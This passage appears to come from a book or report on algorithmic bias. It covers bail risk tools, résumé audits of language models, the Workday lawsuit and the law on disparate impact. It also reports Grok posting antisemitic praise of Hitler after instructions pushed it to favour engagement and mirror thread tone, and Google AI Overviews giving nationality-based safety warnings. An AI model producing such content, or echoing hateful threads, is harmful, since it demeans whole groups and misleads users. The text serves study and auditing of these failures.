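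In a later study reported by Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants will cause trouble.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), a different analysis of New York bail, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Arnold and his colleagues built an algorithm that did not use race and set it to release 73% of defendants, the city's average. It recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who posed the same risk. That gap accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in its recommendations. They solved the missing-data problem in a related way, by estimating what a judge who released almost everyone would have observed.

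The two studies are compatible, since an algorithm can be fairer than the judges it replaces and still treat equally risky people differently. Arnold and colleagues measure a weighted average of gaps in error rates, and under the impossibility results, any well-calibrated tool can be expected to have such gaps where base rates differ. Most of the gap they found came from defendants who would have broken the rules if released. Among these defendants, the algorithm recommended release more often for those who were white, which matches the high false negative rate for white defendants in Broward County.

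The case for algorithms also depends on which algorithm is used. *Psychological AI* reports that US courts have consulted COMPAS about more than a million defendants, but that it predicts reoffending no better than inexperienced people paid small sums online. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment behind this claim and got almost the same result, but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The difference was especially large when people were not told after each answer whether they were right, and judges rarely get such prompt feedback.

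Judges make the final decision, and they may respond unevenly to the algorithm's estimates. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants. Seeing a risk estimate lowered the share of affluent defendants they would jail from 59.5% to 44.4%, and raised the share of poor defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%.

Albright (2024) compared real bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright argues that judges fear blame if someone they release commits a violent crime, and that the recommendation protects them from it. If so, a tool can reduce jailing even when it gives judges no new information about the defendant. Harsh recommendations could presumably increase jailing in the same way.

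### Suspicious drivers

By 2026, US agencies were combining the two uses of prediction by scoring individual people and then sending police to stop them. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) reports that a US Border Patrol program searches licence-plate camera records for driving patterns it classes as suspicious, and that officers then pull the drivers over. Laperruque also cites a woman whom an officer stopped because of her driving pattern while she was on a road trip through several states in September 2025. In September 2026, Techdirt relayed a report by 404 Media that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

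These stops raise the selective labels problem again. A search shows whether a flagged driver was carrying anything illegal, but there is no such information about drivers who weren't stopped. If the program learns from the results of its own stops, it could come to single out whichever kinds of driver it flagged first, like the officer with the urn.

Researchers can still check for racial bias by comparing how often searches of Black and white drivers find contraband. Arnold and colleagues cite a study of Texas, where police stopped Black motorists more often than white ones but did not find contraband correspondingly more often. If searches of flagged Black drivers found contraband less often than searches of flagged white drivers, that would suggest the program flags Black drivers on weaker grounds. This comparison would require the Border Patrol's records of every stop, including those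 where officers found nothing.

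## Screening job applicants

Employers face the selective labels problem too, because a firm never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job. A program trained on a firm's hiring records therefore learns mostly from its recruiters' habits. The standard example is a program Amazon built to rate applicants from one to five stars, which Reuters described in October 2018 in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. The program learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Engineers removed the effect of these terms but couldn't be sure the program wouldn't find other proxies, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

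Researchers have tested today's chatbots by giving them identical résumés under different names. Most of the models show either no clear preference or a small preference for women and for applicants with distinctively Black names.

### Fourteen models, identical résumés

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them paired applications. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

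Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models from eight companies. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model received one applicant at a time, along with the firm, job title and location, and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

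Only pairs that received different answers affect the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from May 2023, only the white-named applicant got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

To check whether chance could explain such a split, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test. If *b* and *c* are the two counts, the test statistic is

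(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

If a model had no real preference, the test statistic would exceed 6.6 in only about one in a hundred tests. The table shows eight of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured white names or men, and a negative gap means it favoured Black names or women.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers (race test) | Only the white name got a "yes" | Only the Black name got a "yes" | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
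|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b (August 2025) | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025) | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
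| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, four showed no clear gap, and none significantly favoured white names. Two of the nine results are no longer significant under a stricter standard that accounts for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues also tested 12 of the later models for gender bias, and found that ten favoured women and two showed no clear gap.

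They write that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6 points found among human recruiters in a field experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. But 1.6 is the gap after a statistical adjustment for differences between employers and occupations. The experiment's abstract gives 2.1 points, almost exactly the model's figure. It seems safer to conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was about as large as that of human employers. The model also selected 91% of applicants for interviews, a far higher share than any real employer would.

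A model's answers can change with the name even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, but the differences almost cancelled out. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Some of these differences may be responses to other things that names suggest, such as social class, and others are probably noise. Gao and colleagues used a setting that is supposed to make a model's answers repeatable, but a Japanese study with the same setting found that identical prompts received different scores about 17% of the time. This noise should affect both groups equally, so it doesn't explain the average gaps, but it would still matter to an applicant who lost an interview because of it.

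### Tests that complicate the reversal

Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal between generations of models. For race, the older generation is a single model. For gender, other studies of older models contradict the idea that those models favoured men.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven models that were current in 2023 or early 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. They combined 120 real résumés with common male and female names, or with neutral names followed by pronouns. Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and the models generally rated them as more qualified.

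When a separate prompt asked what salary to offer, all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less than men on average. The largest gap was in Mistral's offers for consulting jobs, where women were offered 89 cents for every dollar offered to men. Across all industries, the difference was under 3 cents. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have shown these models favouring women, and would have missed a small pay disadvantage that could last as long as a woman kept the job.

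Gerszberg and colleagues also tried to reduce bias by asking the models to explain each answer and by reminding them of the company's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither worked reliably. Asking for explanations cut the likelihood of hiring by 15% to 40% for everyone.

A preference for women also appeared in a Japanese setting, although women hold only about 11% of management posts in Japan, according to Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They had five models score 60 résumés in Japanese under 12 male and 12 female names, for jobs such as doctor, nurse, finance manager and secretary. Female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o had the strongest preference, while Llama 3.3 showed no significant one. The models also gave women higher scores for fitting in with Japanese workplace culture.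 The résumés were American ones that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models, had translated and reformatted, so the results don't show how the models would treat typical Japanese careers.

An instruction to ignore the applicant's name and gender only reduced the gap from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance. Removing the names eliminated almost the entire gap, but the design guaranteed this, because the male and female versions were identical without the name. A real résumé contains other clues to gender, like the chess club in the Amazon case. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

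Hoffstedde and colleagues summarise several earlier studies with similar results. David Rozado found that nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. In JobFair, a test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries examined. But Gao and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3.5 favoured men. These last two tests used different prompts and résumés, so a model's preference evidently depends on how the tester asks as well as when the developer trained it.

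Résumé-ranking software can behave very differently from a chatbot. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used three embedding models to rank résumés by how close each one was to a job description. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85% of the tests and Black-associated names in about 9%. Men's names had a significant advantage in 52% and women's in 11%. These are shares of tests, not jobs, so they can't be compared with Gao's gap of 2.12 points. But they show that white and male names could still have an advantage in models available in 2024.

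Swapping names while holding everything else constant can also miss a stereotype that involves several traits. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues tested ChatGPT for such a stereotype in *Age and gender distortion in online images and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025). When asked to write résumés, it made women younger and less experienced than men, and when evaluating résumés, it rated older men highest. The applicants in each of Gao's pairs had the same age and experience, so that test could not have detected whether a model tends to attribute shorter careers to women.

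A model that starts with no preference may develop one as it makes choices, as happened in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. If an early choice from one group turned out well, their models kept choosing from that group and learned little about the rest. A hiring agent that learned from its own past choices could do the same, just as the police officer in the urn example kept returning to one district. Gao's test can't detect this because the models judged each applicant separately and received no feedback.

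### Post-training as an explanation

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal. In their view, models learned to favour white and male names from raw text, developers then overcorrected, and better methods have since brought some models close to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this description, with a race gap of +2.12 points in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026.

The explanation is plausible because models from eight companies moved in the same direction, and the patterns in the workforce records and web pages they learned from are unlikely to have reversed. The embedding models give it some indirect support, because they learned to match texts rather than to give answers that people approve of, and they still favoured white names.

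But GPT-3.5 had also been trained on human feedback, so post-training alone can't explain why the later models differ from it. If post-training is the cause, developers must have changed how they did it. Gao and colleagues also argue that the race and gender gaps share a mechanism, because the two are correlated across models. Their published figures give a correlation of about 0.31, but it falls to about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the newer models, then, how strongly a model favours Black names doesn't predict how strongly it favours women. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, has the largest gender gap and no significant race gap.

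Hoffstedde and colleagues are more careful about the cause. They found stronger preferences for women in three Western commercial models than in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. This is consistent with an effect of post-training, but they note that their design can't establish the cause. A direct test would give the same résumés to an open model before and after post-training. Until someone does this, overcorrection remains the most likely but unproven explanation for the newer models.

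A model that prefers Black names won't necessarily treat Black applicants better. In the dialect experiments, training on human feedback made GPT-3.5's descriptions of Black people much more favourable but hardly changed its judgements of people who wrote in African American English. A model could therefore favour an applicant's name but mark down their cover letter if it was written in that dialect.

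### Recruiters who follow the model

Companies often say that software only advises and that a person makes the decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues tested how much a human decision-maker protects against a biased system. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. They controlled the system's racial preferences so they could compare its bias with the participants' choices.

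Participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate when the system gave them no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favored one group, participants also favored that group, whichever it was. When the recommendations were most biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time.

This is strong evidence that a biased recommendation can change a decision, because similar participants chose evenly without one. It is weaker evidence about professional recruiters, who have more information and will have to work with the people they hire. But the doctors who reviewed the hospital programme's candidates were also professionals, and they corrected very little of its bias. Human review seems more likely to pass on a model's preference than to remove it, including the newer models' preferences for women and Black applicants.

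### The four-fifths rule

The two main kinds of discrimination in US employment law are disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating people differently because of a trait such as race, and disparate impact, which needs no intent. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex, an employer can defend a rule that has a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

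The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain a rule of thumb for when a difference is large enough to matter. Divide the selection rate of the less successful group by that of the most successful. A result below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The same gap in percentage points can pass or fail, depending on how selective the employer is:

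| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer that selects many | 50% | 47.9% | 0.96 | Passes |
| Employer that selects few | 8% | 5.9% | 0.74 | Fails |
| GPT-3.5-turbo in Gao's test | about 92% | about 90% | 0.98 | Passes |

With a gap of 2.12 points, an employer fails if it selects fewer than 10.6% of white applicants. Real hiring can be that selective. Customers of Workday, a large maker of recruiting software, received more than 356 million applications through its system in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications.

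GPT-3.5-turbo easily satisfies the rule, although the gap between its selection rates is very unlikely to be due to chance. It rejected about 10% of Black-named applicants and 8% of white-named ones, so Black-named applicants were about a quarter more likely to be turned away. Because the rule compares only selection rates, it can make a screener that rejects few applicants seem fairer than it is. In the 2004 experiment, by contrast, human employers called back roughly 9.7% of white-named applicants and 6.5% of Black-named ones, a ratio of 0.67.

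Only one model in Gao's results for race and gender would fail the four-fifths rule. That model was Claude 3 Haiku, and its answer was "yes" for about 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 0.79. Men would therefore have grounds for complaint, since Title VII protects men and white applicants too.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main legal test of hiring software in the United States is a lawsuit against Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed it in February 2023 after being rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a report by Columbus' BIN 1230 that draws on Reuters. Some rejections arrived within hours. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. They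 also allege that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing staff. Workday denies this and says its software assesses only qualifications.

In *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the case to continue on the basis of disparate impact. In a 2025 order, she wrote that the plaintiffs' age claim requires proof of a significant disparity, the specific practice behind it, and a causal link between the two. She also let them notify other applicants over 40 that they could join. One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with a job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that this rating isn't a recommendation. Lin replied that an applicant with a "low" score could count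 as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software never rejects anyone by itself.

On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law. These include claims by people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lin also kept a claim about proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment history. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

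More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes that would also cover race, sex and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, each of which chose its own settings and made its own decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. It has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

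The case shows how hard it is to prove such harm from outside the company. Mobley's lawyers have much less to work with than the researchers in the hospital study, who had the score, the data behind it and information on the patients' later health. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a magistrate judge ruled on 29 May 2026 that Workday did not have to hand over its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' records of applicants.

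Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. The data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages. Workday also points out that the people who joined the suit describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing employers with and without the feature is the right approach, but these accounts come from people who joined the suit because they had been rejected, so they can't show whether the feature changed an applicant's chances. Testing that would require acceptance rates by age at both groups of employers.

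### The law in late 2026

Private lawsuits matter more because the federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give these cases low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, told its staff to close all investigations based on disparate impact. A former Amazon delivery driver sued the EEOC for dropping a complaint about quotas that left too little time for bathroom breaks. A court dismissed the suit in November 2025, partly because the driver could sue Amazon directly.

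The President's order did not change the statute. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, notes that disparate impact claims remain available under federal and state law. But applicants may soon have less official guidance and data to support them. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action on the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, although other agencies could continue to use them. Courts could still compare selection rates without the guidelines, but employers would lose what the law firm Seyfarth describes as the EEOC's long-standing framework for checking their tests.

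On 8 December 2026, the EEOC also voted to end a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of companies to report the demographic make-up of their workforces, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). When the agency first proposed ending the requirement, Commissioner Kotagal objected that disparate impact analyses and employers' own checks depend on such data, as Seyfarth recounts. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't show whether a screening tool rejected one group more often, but they can still be useful evidence. In the Workday case, the magistrate judge ordered the company to produce its own reports because it uses the tools it sells and the figures could show whether it knew of a disparity.

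Some states, by contrast, are strengthening protections against discrimination. Illinois already forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, stops employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the tools don't have to reach any particular score. Colorado has responded to the federal retreat by requiring workforce reports in the format that the EEOC used on 1 March 2026.

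The European Union's AI Act regulates recruitment systems without requiring proof of harm. It classifies them as high-risk, so providers must assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements and monitor it in use. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

### Judging a tool by its outcomes

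Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the disparate impact rule in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows argues that a résumé-scoring program should face the same legal question as any other test: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. A rule that depended on intent would miss most of these cases, because a program can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, as Amazon's did when it penalised women's colleges.

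The main objection is that unequal results don't prove unfair treatment. If one group of applicants has less relevant experience on average, an accurate test will select fewer of them. An employer who fears a lawsuit might then adjust its decisions to equalize the results, which could mean treating individuals differently because of their race. Justice Antonin Scalia raised this conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a promotion test for firefighters. A recent Justice Department opinion relies on Scalia's argument and holds that hiring procedures are "presumptively job-related".

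Former leaders of federal employment agencies have disputed the opinion, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. They point out that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion, and that the majority in *Ricci* had already addressed how the two kinds of discrimination fit together. They also object to the presumption, which would shift much of the burden of proof from employers to applicants. This seems a serious problem for software whose workings and test results are secret, since applicants would have to show that a score is unrelated to the job without seeing how the program produced it.

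The law's second step partly answers the objection about unequal results, because an employer can keep a test with a disparate impact if the test is related to the job. The four-fifths rule works best as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of discrimination. It also needs a paired test alongside it, because it can miss a gap that has no justification. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 points and would pass the rule with a ratio of about 0.93. The résumés in each pair were otherwise identical, so no difference in experience could justify the gap.

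Showing that a score is related to the job is difficult. Suppose a program marks down applicants with gaps in their employment history, as one of the Workday plaintiffs alleges. To defend this, an employer would need to know whether such people perform worse at work, but it has performance records only for those it hired. It could find out by hiring some low-scoring applicants at random and comparing their work with that of its other hires. Few employers would do this voluntarily, although it would also show them whether the software they pay for predicts job performance.

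## Racist and hateful answers from Grok and Google Search

Chatbots and search engines can harm a whole group through what they write about it, while hiring software harms people through decisions about individual applicants. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X. In August 2026, Google's search engine gave advice about being alone with someone that varied with that person's nationality. The two failures had different triggers, and each company's explanation covered only part of what happened.

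### Grok in July 2025

Grok replies in public when an X user tags it in a thread. It receives the thread and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from its developer, xAI. The company began publishing these prompts in May 2025, after Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed those replies on an unauthorised change to the prompt.

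On 6 July, xAI added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Late on 7 July, it changed another part of the software behind the X bot. The next day Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages. In one, it singled out the Jewish-sounding surname of an account that had seemed to celebrate the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and added "every damn time". Antisemites use the phrase to imply that Jews are to blame for whatever has gone wrong. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, stopped the bot from replying in text and removed the "politically incorrect" line.

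Many commentators blamed that line, but on 12 July xAI blamed old instructions, which it said a change on 7 July had accidentally restored for about 16 hours. After experimenting with the instructions, xAI traced the behaviour to three of them. One was to tell it like it is and not fear offending people who are politically correct. Another was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said these instructions made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. It also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

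This explains why Grok changed that day, but not where the antisemitism came from, since none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. A model told to be blunt and match the tone of a thread still has to get its content from the thread or from its training. Some users were deliberately goading Grok, so the threads probably supplied part of it. But Grok could connect a surname, a coded phrase and Hitler only if it had already learned how they were related, so at least some of the material came from training.

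xAI's statement gave no results from its experiments, so nobody outside the company can say how much came from each source. To find out, a tester could put the same questions to the same model with and without the three lines, in threads with and without extremist posts. If Grok praised Hitler only in threads where somebody else already had, it was mostly echoing users. If it did so in a clean thread, the content came from the model. Giving the same instructions to other companies' models would show whether Grok was unusually prone to this.

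### "I'm alone with a…"

Google Search gave racist answers without being goaded. Its AI Overviews are short texts that a language model writes above the ordinary search results, drawing partly on web pages. Tangermann and Christian (2026) published the first press report, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, in the online magazine Futurism on 20 August, following up a Reddit user's discovery. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the overview advised anyone who felt unsafe to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services. It gave similar advice about an Indian, but for a Briton it suggested making a cup of tea.

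French media took up the story after the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video on 23 August comparing the overview's answers about an Italian and an Algerian. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) gives the exact wording. For the Italian, the overview recommended enjoying his charm, but also told the user to trust their intuition if they didn't feel safe. For the Algerian, it went almost straight to the numbers for calling or texting the police. The nationality changed how prominent the safety warning was, but both answers included one, so the contrast is less clean than most retellings suggest.

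Other tests produced a confusing mixture of results:

| Language and type of group | Warning or emergency number | No such warning |
|---|---|---|
| English, nationality or origin | African, Indian, Pakistani | British, Haitian |
| English, religion | Muslim | Christian, Hindu |
| Italian, nationality | Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian, Albanian | Indian, Chinese, German, Norwegian, Israeli |
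| Italian, religion or colour | Christian, white | Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu, Black |
| Russian, nationality or ethnicity | Avar | Belarusian, Uzbek |

The Haitian result comes from HuffPost, as reported in Hajdari's *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*. The overview's answer was that nationality made no difference to being with another person. The English results on religion come from *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (Mitra, 2026). Mitra, who researches search engines, points out that other users got warnings for other religions, and that answers probably vary with the place, time and user. Google may also pick at random among several possible answers instead of always showing the most likely one. The German broadcaster DW also ran a test and got warnings about Indian, Colombian and South African men, according to Outlook India's *Call The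 Police* (2026).

The Italian test was the most systematic. Capoccia (2026), in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, reports that the fact-checking site Facta tested about 45 nationalities on 26 and 27 August. Five drew the same warning, word for word. If 15 of the 45 were nationalities that often face prejudice in Italy, five warnings assigned at random would all fall within that group only about once in 400 tries. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence for prejudice, since it is easy to decide who belongs in the group after seeing the results, but chance alone is still a poor explanation.

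Google replied on X that the results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It added that "these inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group", in a post quoted by Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*. By 26 August, according to Hajdari, the same searches gave HuffPost requests for more context or generic replies. The Italian test shows that the correction didn't reach every language at once. In October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported that Russian searches still produced friendly suggestions for a Belarusian and warnings for an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people from the Caucasus. This is weak evidence, because Life.ru receives Russian state funding and gives few details of its test.

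### A safety response or a learned prejudice

Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag, according to *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), a summary of Futurism's reporting in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. After Futurism contacted Google, searches about nationalities became neutral, but a search about someone from Virginia Beach still produced the warning. This exception supports Google's account, because residents of Virginia Beach are rarely a target of prejudice.

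The Italian results support it as well. The warning included the number of a helpline for victims of violence and stalking. Facta got it for five nationalities when it searched about a woman alone with a man, but only for an Albanian woman when it reversed the sexes. The warning looks like a feature meant to help women who may be in danger.

But "alone" was in every search, including those about Britons and Norwegians, so it can explain why warnings appeared at all, but not why only some nationalities got them. The word and the nationality may have worked together. Suppose the system adds up signs of danger and shows a warning when the total passes 0.5. "Alone with a" contributes 0.45, "Norwegian" 0.02 and "Algerian" 0.08. The Norwegian search scores 0.47 and gets no warning, while the Algerian one scores 0.53 and gets one. Without "alone", neither would come near the threshold. Google would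 then be right that the word set off the warning, and its critics would be right that the system had learned to associate Algerians with danger. As with the invented bank's cut-off, a small difference in scores becomes an all-or-nothing difference in treatment.

The numbers are invented, and Google has not published how its flag works. Its engineers could settle the question by checking the flag's score for each nationality. Outsiders could nearly settle it by repeating each search a few hundred times and changing one part at a time. They could keep "alone" and replace the nationality with a town, a profession or an invented country. If those searches drew warnings as often as "Algerian" did, prejudice wouldn't be needed to explain the warnings. They could also keep the nationality and replace "alone" with "having lunch". If the answers still differed between nationalities, that would show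 that the association doesn't depend on the flag. If the difference disappeared, the model could still be prejudiced, since a prejudice may appear only when the subject is danger.

The French outlet Next, for which Saliou writes, partly separated the two explanations by giving variations of the sentence to Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. To varying degrees, all three were more favourable to the Western nationalities tested than to several African ones. All three also treated *gitans*, a French word for Roma, as dangerous, which Saliou attributes to how common anti-Roma racism is. A fault in Google's search software can't explain what ChatGPT and Claude wrote, so the test is the best evidence that the models had learned some of this bias from text.

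The comparison isn't conclusive, because the three companies may train their models to respond to possible danger in similar ways. The prompts also differed. Hajdari notes that only Gemini responded directly to the bare statement, while ChatGPT and Claude gave a comparable answer only when asked a question. Asking what to do about being alone with somebody already suggests that there is a problem.

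Learned prejudice alone does not easily explain the Haitian answer, since Haitians face a good deal of hostility in the United States. The answer may have been chance, or developers may have trained the model to be careful about Haitians in particular. The Italian warnings about Christians and white people are just as hard to explain this way. Users on X cited similar results in English and French as evidence that Google was not racist against minorities. By then Google was changing its answers, and a hurried correction that covered Muslims and Black people but not Christians and white people would produce this pattern. That is a guess, but it would also explain why "Muslim" triggered the warning in Mitra's English search on 20 August but not in the Italian one a week later.

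Web pages are another possible source. In July 2026, users complained that AI Overviews gave different answers to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a Black doctor. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that Google attributed this to the pages the overview had drawn on, and said that Gemini on its own did not answer that way. If pages about assaults come up more often in searches about some nationalities, an overview could repeat that skew even if the model had not learned it. Comparing answers with and without web access would test this.

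### Removing hateful text from the training data

Developers have tried for years to prevent this by deleting racist and hateful text before training. As earlier sections described, their filters miss hateful captions in image collections and remove harmless writing by minorities. Even if a filter made neither mistake, the model might be bad at recognising hateful text because it had never seen any.

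Shayne Longpre and colleagues measured this drawback in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, on different versions of two large text collections. For some versions, they scored documents with Perspective, the toxicity detector, and removed those above a threshold. The resulting models wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying toxic text and scored lower on standard tests of ability. When the team instead removed the *least* toxic documents, the resulting models were better at identifying toxicity. The models were small by today's standards and did not go through the post-training that chatbots now get.

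Kenneth Li and colleagues studied that missing stage in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained models with about a billion adjustable numbers on C4, the filtered web collection, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text the same and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points. More 4chan made the untreated models more toxic, but it also gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made the problem easier to correct afterwards.

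The correction resembles the one that made Phi-4 choose more African American English, except that it subtracts a direction instead of adding one. While the model is writing, researchers push its internal activity *h* away from a direction *t* that separates toxic from harmless text:

*h*′ = *h* − *a* *t*,

where *a* sets the strength of the push. If some useful concept lies along another direction *u*, the push changes the model's reading of that concept by *a* times the cosine between *t* and *u*. With a push of 10 and a cosine of 0.6, the useful concept shifts by 6. With a cosine of 0.1, it shifts by only 1. A model that has seen little toxic text tends to store toxicity in a direction tangled up with other things, so removing it does more damage. Models that have seen more of it keep it more separate.

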